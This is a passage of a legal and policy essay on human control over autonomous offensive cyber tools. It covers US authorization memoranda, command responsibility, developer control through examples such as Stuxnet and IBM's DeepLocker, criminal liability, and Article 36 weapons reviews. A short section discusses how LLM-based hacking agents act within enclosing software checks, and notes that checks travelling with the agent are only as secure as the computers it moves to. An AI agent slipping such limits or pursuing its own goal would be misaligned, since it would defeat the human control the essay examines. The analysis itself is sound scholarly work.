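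The Biden administration reviewed NSPM-13 in 2022. *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lin, 2022) described the expected changes as refinements of the existing policy, and CyberScoop's *State to gain authorities to monitor DOD cyber ops* reported an agreement to give the State Department a monitoring role. Four people told DiMolfetta (*Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*) that the second Trump administration planned to re-examine the memorandum as it carried out a new cyber strategy. The White House published the strategy on 6 March 2026, and *Trump's Cyber Strategy* (Fattahi, 2026) read it as a decisive turn towards offensive operations. No completed revision of NSPM-13 appears to be public, so the current extent of the delegation is uncertain.

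A separate memorandum, which Trump signed on 12 August 2026, concerns criminals rather than enemy forces. It creates a programme in which American companies carry out surveillance and "cyber effects" operations against foreign criminal organizations, under federal direction and control, according to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) states that the companies may propose operations themselves. But they need the government's express written approval before conducting effects operations, according to the law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* (2026).

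An official who rules on a concrete proposal is in much the same position as Ekelhof's targeting cell, and can ask which computers the operation will affect and how. Congress could not ask that when it passed section 1642, because it was not considering a particular operation. Both decisions are authorizations, but the official's provides much more control.

### How autonomy moves authority

Deeks argues that autonomous cyber tools will shift power over the use of force towards the executive and away from legislatures. Legislators may not know that a tool exists, or may not understand it. Members of Congress struggled for months to see NSPM-13, which sets out how the executive approves operations. Once the military has deployed an autonomous tool that can cause substantial harm in foreign networks, there is no time to consult Congress about a particular operation. Even a report within 48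 hours may arrive after two states' systems have escalated a confrontation. Operations are also difficult to investigate afterwards, because journalists have no battlefield to visit and a trained model's outputs can be hard to explain.

Within the executive, Deeks expects the military to gain influence over foreign and justice ministries, since its coders and operators understand the tools best. For the same reason, computer scientists may gain influence over lawyers inside each agency. But she thinks influence could also shift the other way, because programmers have to settle much of an autonomous tool's behaviour in advance, which gives diplomats and civilian lawyers time to influence choices that officers in the field would otherwise make alone.

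Much of this is a forecast, but one of her most concrete examples of officials misunderstanding their own technology comes from surveillance. In 2013 the US Director of National Intelligence explained that the National Security Agency had failed to comply with court orders on its collection of telephone records because the system was complex and different parts of the agency did not share an understanding of how it worked. As a result, the agency unintentionally misdescribed the system to the court responsible for supervising it. A minister can easily misunderstand a tool described in a one-page summary, given that the agency misunderstood a system it ran every day.

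Autonomy therefore makes campaign authorization more important and harder to do well. When nobody makes a decision after release, human control depends more on the terms set beforehand. But the people who set those terms rely on programmers to explain what the tool will do.

Deeks wants legislatures to specify the contexts and adversaries for which the military may use autonomous tools and the foreseeable effects they will tolerate, and to require hard stops on escalation. Section 1642 already requires the government to identify who is behind a hostile campaign before acting under it, so a tool that struck back automatically at any intruder would be hard to justify. Its designers would have to make it respond only to technical signatures of the four states named in the section, which would turn a limit in the authorization into an encoded constraint. However, Deeks notes that a president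 might claim constitutional authority to act without the statute.

### Command responsibility

Criminal law gives another reason to examine people high in the hierarchy. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) apply the doctrine to autonomous cyber weapons by treating the weapon as the subordinate. They use this doctrine because more direct forms of liability require intent or knowledge, which a commander may lack when a weapon chooses its own targets in a changing environment.

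Buchan and Tsagourias work mainly from Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court. Under Article 28, commanders are responsible for their subordinates' crimes only if they had effective control over those subordinates, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. Formal rank creates only a presumption of effective control. With a cyber weapon, this ability depends on whether its programmers confined it to particular targets, networks and periods, and on whether the commander can monitor it, change its instructions or switch it off. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander with such powers has effective control. They are more doubtful about weapons like Stuxnet, which operated in a network with no internet connection and could not communicate with its operators.

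Command responsibility also requires that the commander knew or should have known about the crimes. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda required some information that put the commander on notice. Under the Rome Statute, commanders are expected to find out for themselves, so they cannot plead ignorance of the technology. If a tool mistakes a civilian network for a military one during an exercise, the commander should realize that it may do so again. A commander need not foresee everything that a learning system might do, but Buchan and Tsagourias say that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon that he or she had no control over. Taken literally, that standard would rule out many tools built for isolated networks, including Stuxnet.

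Finally, the commander must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation. Before release, these measures include testing the weapon, limiting where and when it can operate, and including a list of protected targets in its software. After release, the commander may have to recode or deactivate the weapon. If the commander can no longer access it, they may have to warn the enemy that the weapon is on its network, which most commanders will be reluctant to do.

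Commanders can also change between release and harm, as when one officer plants a logic bomb that goes off under the next. International courts have refused to hold successors responsible for crimes committed before they took command. Buchan and Tsagourias would require a successor who learns of the bomb to try to stop it, and also to deal with past crimes.

The comparison with soldiers is strained in several places. Soldiers who lose contact with headquarters can still recognize a hospital, but a tool that loses contact can detect only what its programmers built it to detect. If a weapon goes rogue and pursues a goal of its own, Buchan and Tsagourias accept that the commander no longer has effective control and that command responsibility does not apply, which would exclude the most alarming kind of failure. Because no one can punish software, they also rely on a broader meaning of "repress"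 that includes restraining or withdrawing the weapon.

A more basic problem is that command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, which software lacks. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a weapon could count as aware of consequences that its code specifies, but they prefer to treat the wrongful act as the crime, whatever the state of mind behind it. They argue that a commander who fails to stop a mentally impaired soldier from killing civilians is still responsible. The comparison is reasonable for a weapon that singles out a civilian network, but it works less well for accidents. Hitting a house with an artillery shell by mistake is not in itself a war crime, and it is hard to see why a similar mistake should become one because software caused it.

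Even if we accept the extension, it applies better to a commander who supervises the tool than to an authority that approves the campaign and hears no more about it. A minister may hold some of the powers that the court's trial judges in the *Bemba* case listed as signs of effective control, such as the power to send forces into action and withdraw them. But the court looks for control around the time of the crimes, and its appeals judges also considered the limits on what a distant commander could do. Command responsibility depends on a continuing ability to intervene, which approving a campaign at the start does not provide.

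### An authorization that names no target

An authority can control only what it has decided, which may be very little. Ekelhof's targeting cell approved a single position, while section 1642 would cover thousands of different operations, some careful and some reckless. The fact that an operation fell within such a broad approval is therefore almost no evidence that anyone controlled it.

An authority that approves a campaign in general terms must answer for that choice. Armies normally work this way, since a head of government can't approve every target. But judging that choice means assessing whether leaders delegated sensibly, and they might have done so even though their forces then lost control of a particular attack.

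In the worked example, the military authority was more specific than Congress because it named a lawful class of targets, the enemy's fuel depots. If we assess control only at authorization, the operation passes despite the damage at the water plant. It would also have passed if the tool had damaged 2 controllers at depots and 12 at water plants, instead of the reverse, because the authorization would have been the same.

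The argument fails because it assumes that everyone who acts later works within the authorization. Although the people did, the software did not, because nobody had programmed it to target only fuel depots. The systems in the pilot's aircraft contained the details of an approved target, while the operator's tool was programmed only with the type of machine to look for.

The authority could have prevented this without choosing any targets itself. It could have banned self-copying tools from the campaign, demanded proof that a tool could distinguish a depot from other sites, or required its own approval before such tools were released. How much we should blame it for doing none of these depends on what it expected. If it knew its forces were likely to use a self-copying tool, it should have asked how the tool would recognize a depot. The omission is easier to excuse if it expected air strikes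 and someone chose the tool later.

The authority would probably not be liable under command responsibility either. If nobody could recall the tool after release, it is doubtful that the authority had effective control. The example leaves open whether the authority should have known about the danger, and damage that nobody intended may not be a crime.

The authority decided that the enemy's fuel depots were worth attacking, a decision neither the programmers nor the operator could make for it. The programmers' condition, not the authority, determined which controllers would break.

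## The argument that developers hold the control

The programmers wrote the condition that matched two controllers at a water plant, so tool design is an obvious place to look for human control. The argument for looking there goes like this:

1. Software determines what a cyber tool does, including when it copies itself and when it does damage.
2. People wrote that software.
3. After release, the tool often works too fast for an operator to follow, or on networks the operator cannot reach, which leaves the operator little to do.
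4. The people who encoded the constraints therefore exercise most of the control.

Tim McFarland, a researcher on the law of military technology, made the first half of this argument in a 2018 post on the ICRC's humanitarian law blog, under the heading "Autonomous control is human control". He wrote that a computer runs an autonomous weapon by following human-written instructions. These may set out fixed steps or describe how the system is to learn from its surroundings. Either way, unless the system malfunctions, they determine when it attacks and how it responds to change. So an armed force that picks an autonomous weapon is still relying on human decisions rather than a machine's, but it is choosing a decision process that humans defined in advance over a decision that a human makes during the attack.

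This usefully corrects the common picture of a weapon that takes over from its operators, but McFarland did not conclude that developers hold most of the control. He thought that whoever activates the weapon still decides to attack, although the decision may be broad and more like setting a policy than picking a target. He used "meaningful human control" to mean whatever human or technical measures keep an operation within the commander's intent and the law. Anyone who argues from this definition that developers hold most of the control also has to show that operators contribute little.

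Operators lose control of cyber operations because of speed and lost contact, not because the software was programmed in advance. A remark by Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland, two specialists in the legal review of weapons, seems to support the argument that developers hold the control. They wrote that cyber capabilities "contain an inherent tendency towards autonomous functionality", and Liivoja and Väljataga quote them when they trace this tendency to programming in advance. But a spreadsheet is also programmed in advance, and it does nothing until its user presses a key. Speed and loss of contact vary from one operation to another. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password, for example, may stay in contact for months.

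Developers also decide whether a tool reports back, waits for permission or accepts an order to stop. If an operator can do nothing after release, it is often because somebody designed the tool that way. This strengthens the argument, since developers then decide how much control is left for anyone else.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the strongest example supporting the argument. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered the worm in June 2010, and investigators found that it targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. The worm needed human help to get into the plant's computers, as Liivoja and Väljataga note, but from then on it manipulated them without real-time instructions from its creators.

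The worm copied itself from one Windows computer to another and looked on each for the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers. Where it found the software, it checked whether a particular type of controller was running a large group of motor drives from either of two manufacturers, at speeds that suit centrifuges and few other machines. If everything matched, the worm made the centrifuges spin too fast and then too slowly, while the plant's staff saw recordings of normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

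If the equipment did not match, the worm left it alone but could still copy itself onward. Its designers also limited the copying. A copy on a memory stick erased itself after infecting three computers, and every copy was programmed to stop spreading after 24 June 2012.

The worm nevertheless spread far beyond one plant. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by the end of September 2010, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. An earlier version, which Symantec identified in 2013, had spread only through engineers' project files, so somebody later chose to let the worm spread more freely. Yet there is no public record of it damaging machinery anywhere except Natanz, and its designers limited what it could damage much more strictly than where it could spread.

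For that reason, several writers on cyber law think that Stuxnet would probably have complied with distinction and proportionality if a belligerent had used it in an armed conflict. On distinction, they point to conditions that confined the damage to one kind of installation. On proportionality, the expected civilian harm was mostly the nuisance of cleaning infected computers, and the Tallinn experts did not consider malware of this type unlawful merely because it spread harmlessly. These judgments rest on public information about a peacetime operation, and experts disagree on whether it would have triggered the law of armed conflict at all. They also assume that the centrifuges were a military objective, although Iran has always described its enrichment programme as civilian.

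Jason Healey, an analyst of cyber conflict, thought in 2013 that Stuxnet was probably the first autonomous weapon, because "an algorithm, not a human hand" pulled its trigger. On McFarland's account, this contrast is mistaken because people acted on the centrifuges through the algorithm. No operator made any choices between the worm's arrival in the plant and the damage, but the damage still occurred where somebody had intended, so it is hard to say that nobody was in control.

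But the conditions depended on accurate intelligence. Somebody had found out which drives the plant used, how many there were and how fast they ran, and had passed this to the programmers, who may also have tested the worm on similar machines. In effect, the design team did the targeting. Stuxnet is strong evidence that developers can control an attack when they know the target that well, but it isn't evidence about teams that write tools for unspecified future wars.

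### What developers do not know

Other developers often know much less about the target, the date of the attack or the civilians nearby, and some of these facts are not settled when they write the code. Whether an object is a military objective depends on its use at the time of the attack. If an army hands a fuel depot over to a relief agency, a condition in the code that matches the depot's equipment will still match it. Proportionality is even harder to assess, because a programmer cannot estimate the military advantage of breaking a pump in a war that has not started.

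A commander can narrow this gap by verifying a list of targets shortly before the attack, weighing the expected harm against the advantage, and having the result written into the tool. The tool's operation is then based on a recent judgment, but the commander made that judgment, and the developers only provided a way to enter it.

The roles can also overlap. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), a chapter on the criminal responsibility of people who program self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, points out that an armed force may ask programmers to update a weapon or change its target parameters before or during an operation. These programmers may be able to foresee the risks of a specific attack as well as the weapon's general risks. Whether the argument holds for a given developer therefore depends on when the developer did the work and what they had been told.

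Some legal rules are hard to turn into code, even for a well-informed programmer. The same chapter compares speed limits, which are precise, with the duty to drive carefully, which depends on context, and finds that much of the law of armed conflict is closer to the second. It suggests that programmers would need to work with military lawyers and operators to encode such rules. In practice, because software cannot directly detect whether a machine is a military objective, programmers have it check for something it can detect, such as the machine's model or configuration, and hope that the two coincide. At Natanz they coincided almost perfectly. How often they do elsewhere depends on facts outside the code, which the programmers may be unable to check.

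Determining how a weapon behaves is therefore different from judging an attack. An engineer who sets the weight at which a land mine goes off determines that a truck will trigger it and a hare will not. Few people would say that this engineer controlled the destruction of a particular truck, because a soldier chose the road. The comparison somewhat understates developers' control, since a mine stays where the soldier put it, whereas a self-copying tool spreads on its own and the conditions written into it partly determine what it attacks. Developers of such tools have more control than weapons engineers usually do, but they have less access than the soldier did to the information needed to use it well.

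*Are Programmers in or out of Control?* reports an account of meaningful human control that requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have in the world. A developer could be that person. But the effects of a cyber tool depend heavily on where someone releases it, so a developer who understands the tool perfectly may still not understand its effects.

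### Software that learns or works from a prompt

McFarland's first step, that software determines the weapon's behaviour, is plainly true of Stuxnet, whose conditions an analyst could read. It is less clearly true of software that learns. A reader of his post objected that humans may control the machine until it learns something, but they cannot anticipate what it will learn. Someone, evidently McFarland, replied that developers must limit in advance what behaviour a system can learn, so that they can guarantee that any behaviour it learns is lawful. The reply left open whether developers must foresee every possible change or only keep the system within acceptable limits.

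The second of these is the only realistic standard, and it is less of a concession than it sounds, because we can limit a system without being able to explain it. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), even the developers of many advanced AI systems cannot fully explain how a given output came about. That makes an attack hard to investigate afterwards, but a programmer can still cut off the system's access to everything outside a certain network.

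The problem is greater when the software has learned the constraint from data. In 2018 researchers at IBM demonstrated DeepLocker, experimental malware that stays dormant until a trained model recognises its target, for example by face, voice or location. Its developers chose the target and could measure the model's error rate on the examples they had, but they could not work out what else would trigger the malware by reading the learned condition.

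*Are Programmers in or out of Control?* divides such failures according to what a programmer could have foreseen. The programmer is in principle responsible for faulty design of the algorithm, but generally not for errors by the people who labelled the training data, or for failures that occur because an enemy has changed tactics so much that the data no longer resemble the battlefield. The chapter assumes that programmers do not yet know enough about the reliability of data and machine learning to owe a duty of care over it, but allows that they may at some point. That assumption is generous, because adversaries are known to change their behaviour, and a developer who ignores this possibility has chosen to do so even if they did not foresee the particular change.

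McFarland's reply is harder to defend for agents built on general-purpose models. In such an agent, a large language model receives an objective in ordinary words, plans the steps and uses other software to carry them out. One company may have trained the model, another team may have connected it to hacking tools, and an operator may have written the prompt an hour before the attack. All of them shaped what the agent will do on the fifth computer it enters, but none of them specified it, and the operator's few sentences may matter more than months of work by the others. If so, a decision about the attack has moved from design to use, which is nearly the opposite of what the argument concludes.

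Developers can still enclose the agent in ordinary software that checks each action and blocks any outside a fixed list of networks, functions or hours. McFarland's reply holds for these limits because they are encoded constraints like Stuxnet's. They work even if the model reasons oddly, provided that the agent cannot alter them. However, the agent has to stay connected to the operator's servers if the checks run there, and checks that travel with the agent are only as secure as the computers it moves to.

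McFarland's reply fails for choices the agent makes within the limits. Suppose an operator tells an agent to stop fuel deliveries to an enemy base, on a network where the base shares equipment with a town. The agent might close a valve at the depot or cut power to the pumping station, and only one of these leaves the town with heating. Testing gives developers only a sample of how the model behaves with prompts like this one, well short of the guarantee the reply requires. The limits would have to be so tight that every permitted action was lawful, and on a shared network that may leave the agent with little it can do. The reply is therefore best read as a condition for using such systems, and it does not establish that their developers control them.

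### Suppliers and their customers

Much of the relevant software comes from companies rather than from developers inside the armed forces. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* notes that armed forces increasingly depend on private providers for cyber security, cloud storage and AI tools. A company may sell one product to a dozen customers without ever meeting the people who use it, and may not know that a customer is at war.

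Such a supplier encodes constraints that shape every later attack. For the purposes of McFarland's first two steps, the supplier has as much control as Stuxnet's developers had. But it would be strange to say that the supplier controlled the attack when a customer picked the enemy, the week and the network. If the customer can also change the constraints before release, the customer does part of the design too. The American companies in the new federal programme against foreign criminal groups are in a different position, because their programmers could know the target in some detail.

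Many people also contribute to a large product. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* acknowledges that "programmer" is a simplified term for developers, data labellers, component makers and others inside and outside a company. When a team has a model write some of the code, people write only the specification and the tests for that code. People still made the software, but it may be impossible to name one of them who understood all of it. With enough contributors, control by the developers becomes control by an organisation, and we would have to ask who in it had the authority to refuse a sale or insist on a safeguard.

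### Does criminal responsibility follow control?

So far the law has tended to look at users first when something goes wrong, though we might expect developers to answer for it if they hold most of the control. When a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, American safety investigators found failings by both the company and the safety driver, as *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* recounts. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of Uber and later charged the driver.

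The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians and, in international conflicts, against civilian objects. Judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC) have described directing an attack as selecting the target and deciding on the attack. Stuxnet's programmers arguably helped select a target. People who write a tool for unknown future use neither select a target nor decide on an attack.

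Causation is a further obstacle. The harm would usually not have happened without the programmer's work, but the same is true of the chip maker's work. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* therefore proposes a narrower test, under which programmers are responsible for risks that they could understand and foresee and that fell within their function. Under this test, a programmer could be the cause of an unlawful attack even though other people acted in between. Nothing else in this literature goes further towards treating developers as the ones in control, yet the chapter still ties their responsibility to foresight, which developers far from the war tend to lack. The Statute also requires that the conduct take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it. Code written in peacetime hardly meets this requirement, unless one accepts the chapter's suggestion that a programmer's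 control continues after the programming ends.

The mental element is harder still. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, imagines three soldiers who each deploy an autonomous tool that then attacks civilians. The first knew and intended that it would do so, and is guilty. The second had no reason to doubt the tool and is blameless. The third had reason to doubt it but was not certain, and deployed it anyway. This soldier was careless or reckless, which does not meet the Statute's ordinary requirement of intent and knowledge. Jain calls this a responsibility gap, or more exactly a culpability gap, because the law was breached and a person acted badly, but nobody had the guilty mind that the crime requires. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons, which may do things that look like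 war crimes although no individual acted intentionally or recklessly.

Jain adopts McFarland's view that autonomy is a form of control because humans set the tool's parameters. But Jain denies that this closes the gap, because the court asks what the accused had in mind, and the accused is usually the soldier, who set none of the parameters.

Jain argues that some of the gap closes in practice because courts infer intent from what people do. A court can conclude without a confession that a man who stabbed another in the stomach meant to kill him. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used this reasoning for a shell that hit the Markale market in Sarajevo in 1994. It found that the shell came from Serb-held territory, that the market was the target and that there was nothing military nearby, and it concluded that the attack on civilians was intentional or reckless. For a cyber tool, a court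 could look at the tool's known limits, its test record and the precautions the soldier took. If any reasonable commander would have realised that the tool would attack civilians, the court may presume that the soldier knew and intended this, though the soldier can rebut the presumption.

The standard remains very high. A court would ask what the soldier *must* have known, not what they should have known, and ICC judges have described the necessary foresight of consequences as virtual certainty. Jain accepts that the inference works only in egregious cases, and that it blurs the line between intent and extreme recklessness. A soldier who was 95 per cent sure that civilians would be hit might be convicted, but one who merely had a bad feeling about the tool would not be.

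Jain writes about soldiers, but a developer is usually harder to convict on the same reasoning. The inference depends on circumstances close to the attack, such as what stood near the market. Someone who finished a tool two years earlier can hardly have been virtually certain that it would hit a particular civilian site when nobody had yet chosen a target near it, unless the tool was so crude that it would strike civilians almost wherever it was released. According to *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, negligent programming cannot be a war crime, and whether recklessness is enough under the Rome Statute is disputed. The chapter warns that if recklessness is not enough, programmers will escape responsibility in most of the cases we should expect.

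Developers could also be liable for helping someone else commit a crime. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) treats the Statute as technology-neutral and applicable to crimes that people commit or facilitate by cyber means. The office issued the final policy on 3 December 2025, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The final policy, in a passage quoted by GMA News, keeps the draft's statement that the office is prepared to prosecute facilitators as well as perpetrators. Facilitation includes aiding and abetting. Chatham House, a British research institute, concluded that technology companies, among others, need to be aware of their potential responsibility.

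Most developers face little risk of prosecution. Just Security warns company employees only where they "purposefully facilitate" or further a crime, and selling a tool that a customer later misuses does not meet that standard. A developer also cannot be an accomplice unless there is a crime, which rules out liability as an accomplice if the soldier who released the tool falls into Jain's gap. Finally, the prosecutor takes only sufficiently grave cases, which often means those involving serious harm to large numbers of people.

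The policy does not settle how to assign responsibility when AI makes it hard to connect the developer's intentions with the result. The ICCBA, the bar association for lawyers at the court, complained that the draft did not adequately address attribution for semi-autonomous or opaque systems. ASIL's summary of the final version mentions a need to understand how autonomous AI affects responsibility. According to the draft, no cyber-enabled crime had yet come before the court in any detail, so judges had not had occasion to resolve the question.

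Criminal responsibility depends much more on knowledge and intent than on control over the software. This does not refute the argument that developers hold the control, because a person can control an act without being criminally responsible for its results, as a careless surgeon may. For cases that criminal responsibility does not cover, Jain would hold the belligerent party itself responsible under the law of armed conflict, where negligence or recklessness is enough if it leads to an unreasonable error in attack. That seems right for remedies, and it avoids having to single out one guilty programmer. It also prevents a state from excusing itself by showing that its software developers made the mistake.

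### The controller's model and its owner

In the worked example, the programmers' condition did what they wrote it to do. If control means that software behaves as its programmers specified, they had complete control of the operation, including the damage at the water plant.

That cannot be what people want when they ask for human control, because nobody decided to damage a water plant. The programmers decided that the tool should break one model of controller, but they did so before there was a campaign, so they did not know whose controllers would matter and had no control over who would be harmed.

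Stuxnet's designers avoided this by making it check for an arrangement of equipment that hardly existed outside enrichment plants. The fuel-depot tool could have had a similar condition that checked for tanks, pumps and meters connected as they are in depots. But somebody would have had to study the enemy's depots two years before anyone planned to attack them. An armed force that writes tools in advance will not usually have that information.

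The programmers still bear some responsibility. They knew that their condition specified a general-purpose product, since controllers that run pumps and valves are as useful to a waterworks as to a fuel depot. Even without foreseeing this campaign, they could have realised that a model number does not identify the owner. They could have made the tool refuse to act until someone supplied details that identified particular sites. Failing that, they could have added a paragraph to its documentation explaining that it recognised only the controller model. Whether this would have helped depends on whether somebody kept the documentation for two years and showed it to the operator.

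## What a legal review of a cyber tool can show

The programmers' warning would have been more likely to reach the operator if a lawyer had made passing it on a condition of approving the tool. A lawyer could set such a condition during the review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which obliges states to examine new weapons before using them. This review is the only established procedure for examining control at the design stage.

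### The duty to review

Article 36 covers any "new weapon, means or method of warfare". A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether the Protocol, or any other rule of international law that binds the state, would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies in peacetime and can begin before anyone has written much code. The state carries out the review itself, in whatever form it chooses, and need not publish the result.

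Lawyers disagree about how far this duty binds states outside the Protocol, such as the United States. The ICRC derives a similar duty for every state from the Geneva Conventions, which require states to "respect and ensure respect" for their rules. In *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations as Weapons, Means, or Methods*, Biller and Schmitt (2019) find it unclear whether Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have joined. They note that the ICRC's own study of customary law contains no such duty.

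In Rule 110, the Tallinn experts said that every state must ensure that the cyber means of warfare it acquires or uses comply with the law. They could not agree on whether this duty begins during development, or on whether it also covers methods of warfare. Most of them thought that a state not party to the Protocol could skip a formal review if a legal adviser at the right level of command gave advice.

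The United States reviews cyber weapons as a matter of policy. Its Law of War Manual gives a destructive virus programmed to spread uncontrollably through civilian internet systems as a clear example of a weapon that would fail.

### Whether code is a weapon

Tallinn Rule 103 defines the means of cyber warfare as cyber weapons and their associated systems, and the methods as the tactics, techniques and procedures by which forces conduct hostilities. The Tallinn experts counted software as a weapon if it is used, designed or intended to cause the kind of harm that makes an operation an attack.

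Schmitt directed the Tallinn project, but he and Biller now reject this classification. They surveyed how weapons do damage, from blast to radiation to disease, and concluded that a weapon always harms its target directly. Code, they argue, is only a set of instructions, and the target's own machinery does the harm by following them. They compare code to a false altitude that an air traffic controller gives a pilot. The controller is responsible for the crash, but nobody would call the message a weapon. On this view, code can never be a means of warfare, though using it against an enemy can be a method of warfare.

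If a cyber tool is a weapon, a state party to the Protocol must review that tool. If it is only part of a method, Biller and Schmitt would have the state review the general category of technique, and a state outside the Protocol would have no legal duty to review anything.

Boothby (2013), in *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare*, defends the wider view. He argues that designed or intended violent consequences decide whether a tool is a weapon, however many steps lead to them. On this view, a tool that damages a water treatment plant through its control system is a weapon because an attacker has applied it to everything along that chain, including the plant.

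Boothby's view better suits the purpose of a review, which is to find out in advance whether people can limit the harm a weapon does. Whether the energy comes from the weapon or from the victim's pump makes little difference to that. A review by category would also miss the problem in the worked example, which lay in one condition in one tool, even though self-copying sabotage tools may be acceptable as a category.

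Biller and Schmitt are right that reviewing every piece of code would be a heavy burden, because operators tailor tools to particular flaws and sometimes write code during an operation. But this is a better argument for a quick review than for no review, and it is weakest for self-copying tools, which programmers usually have to finish before release. Some governments require reviews as a matter of policy. The US Air Force stated in 2018 that cyber capabilities are not weapons, but it still requires legal reviews of the relevant ones.

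### The nine parts of a review

In their chapter of the volume edited by Liivoja and Väljataga, Tattersall and Copeland propose a nine-part review for autonomous cyber capabilities. No state is known to follow it in full.

Part 1 is a technical description in which engineers explain how the tool spreads, which flaw it exploits, what triggers the payload and what the payload does. They also record the tool's safeguards and any point at which a person can override it. This written record lets people outside the design team question the constraints encoded in the tool.

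Part 2 describes the tool's "normal or expected use", meaning the kinds of target, the intended harm and how the tool causes it. States that conduct reviews have generally considered only normal use, although the article's phrase "some or all circumstances", read literally, would require them to anticipate every possible use. The committee that worked on the article in 1975 did not want that, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

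Through this description, the later user can learn what the designer assumed. Manuals and training courses teach the people who fire a missile how its engineers and lawyers expected it to be used. A cyber tool may never have a training course, because a state often builds it in secret for a single task. Tattersall and Copeland see some advantage in this, since reviewers need to examine only that task, but they add that reusing the tool in a different operation would probably require another review.

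The tool in the worked example was finished before anyone had a task for it. Suppose the reviewers had written that its normal use was to break one model of controller at enemy military sites. The limit to military sites would have been only a hope, because nothing in the code enforced it. A good reviewer would have asked who else owned such controllers. For a tool that destroys files, Tattersall and Copeland would have reviewers check whether the target system is unusual enough that connected civilian systems would be safe. If the reviewers had instead approved the tool only for isolated military networks, releasing it to spread across 2,400 computers would have been outside its normal use, and the operator would have had a clear reason to stop and ask.

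Adaptive software makes normal use harder to define because it may change how it pursues the same goal. Tattersall and Copeland would accept uncertainty about the method if the effects are predictable or someone can limit them, and they expect states to restrict or forbid uses that reviewers cannot analyse. An agent that works from a prompt hardly has a normal use until someone writes the prompt, so reviewers would have to focus on the limits built around the agent.

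Part 3 determines whether the tool is a new weapon, means or method, and which of its components need review. International law gives no guidance on components. A state might examine only the code that directly selects and attacks targets, or everything that could do serious harm, including code left behind on other people's computers. For a self-copying tool, the narrower choice could leave out how it spreads, which is the behaviour operators find hardest to control after release.

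In Part 4, reviewers check whether a specific ban covers the tool. Tattersall and Copeland knew of no such ban on autonomous cyber capabilities in 2021, so this part of the review can show little about human control unless a state decides that its tool is a booby trap.

Part 5 applies the general rules on weapons. Reviewers ask whether the tool would cause unnecessary suffering, be indiscriminate or severely damage the environment. With an ordinary weapon they can largely stop there, because they presume that soldiers will use it lawfully. Tattersall and Copeland argue that this presumption fails when software carries out targeting decisions. Reviewers must then also test whether the tool can follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in its normal use. This test is the procedure's most direct examination of control, because reviewers treat the design as a set of targeting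 decisions that people made early.

Tattersall and Copeland describe five stages of testing:

1. Reviewers check the code and any training data.
2. Testers run the tool on a copy of the target device.
3. They run it on a simulated network.
4. They add a physical scale model of the target.
5. They try it in a live environment, probably without the component that does the damage.

The last two stages will not always be possible, although only live testing exposes the tool to conditions that nobody planned.

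The results should show whether the tool meets a numerical standard, such as 98 or 99 per cent certainty that an object is a military objective. Such figures depend heavily on what the testers count. The tool in the worked example would score 100 per cent for finding the right model of controller but 86 per cent for finding fuel depots. In a simulated network containing only depots, it would score 100 per cent on both measures.

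Proportionality is harder to test. Tattersall and Copeland wrote that no algorithm could yet make the full assessment that a human makes, so reviewers may have to limit a tool to targets where civilian damage is unlikely.

Much of Part 6, which covers other international law, concerns where copies of the tool go. Code that stays on untargeted computers may be harmless, but somebody could adapt and reuse it, so a state may want the tool to stop spreading or erase itself. Copies may also cross neutral countries. An old rule forbids belligerents to move munitions across neutral territory, while another lets them use neutral telegraph cables, and lawyers disagree about which applies to malware. The answers to these questions show whether the designers controlled the tool's movement as well as its damage.

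Part 7 deals with public interest and the Martens clause, a provision from 1899 that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have relied on the clause, and a reviewer could use it to object to the absence of a human decision in itself. States disagree about whether the clause is strong enough to support that objection.

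In Part 8, reviewers check for domestic laws that stop the armed forces from holding or using the tool. This reveals little about human control unless such a law requires a human decision.

In Part 9, the reviewers clear the tool, refuse clearance or clear it with conditions, which can include limits on where it operates and a requirement for human control. Tattersall and Copeland also propose that the reviewers state what kinds of change require a new review. The review can bind the operator through these conditions, provided that somebody tells the operator about them.

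### Malware that looks for one controller

NATO CCDCOE's *Scenario 10*, a hypothetical case in the Cyber Law Toolkit, closely resembles the worked example. State A writes self-replicating malware that checks each computer for a controller several states use to automate the maintenance of military equipment. If the malware finds the controller, it alters the maintenance process so that the machines wreck the equipment they are supposed to service. Otherwise, it tries to spread further and then shuts itself down on that computer. Tests show that every infected computer slows down significantly for a short time.

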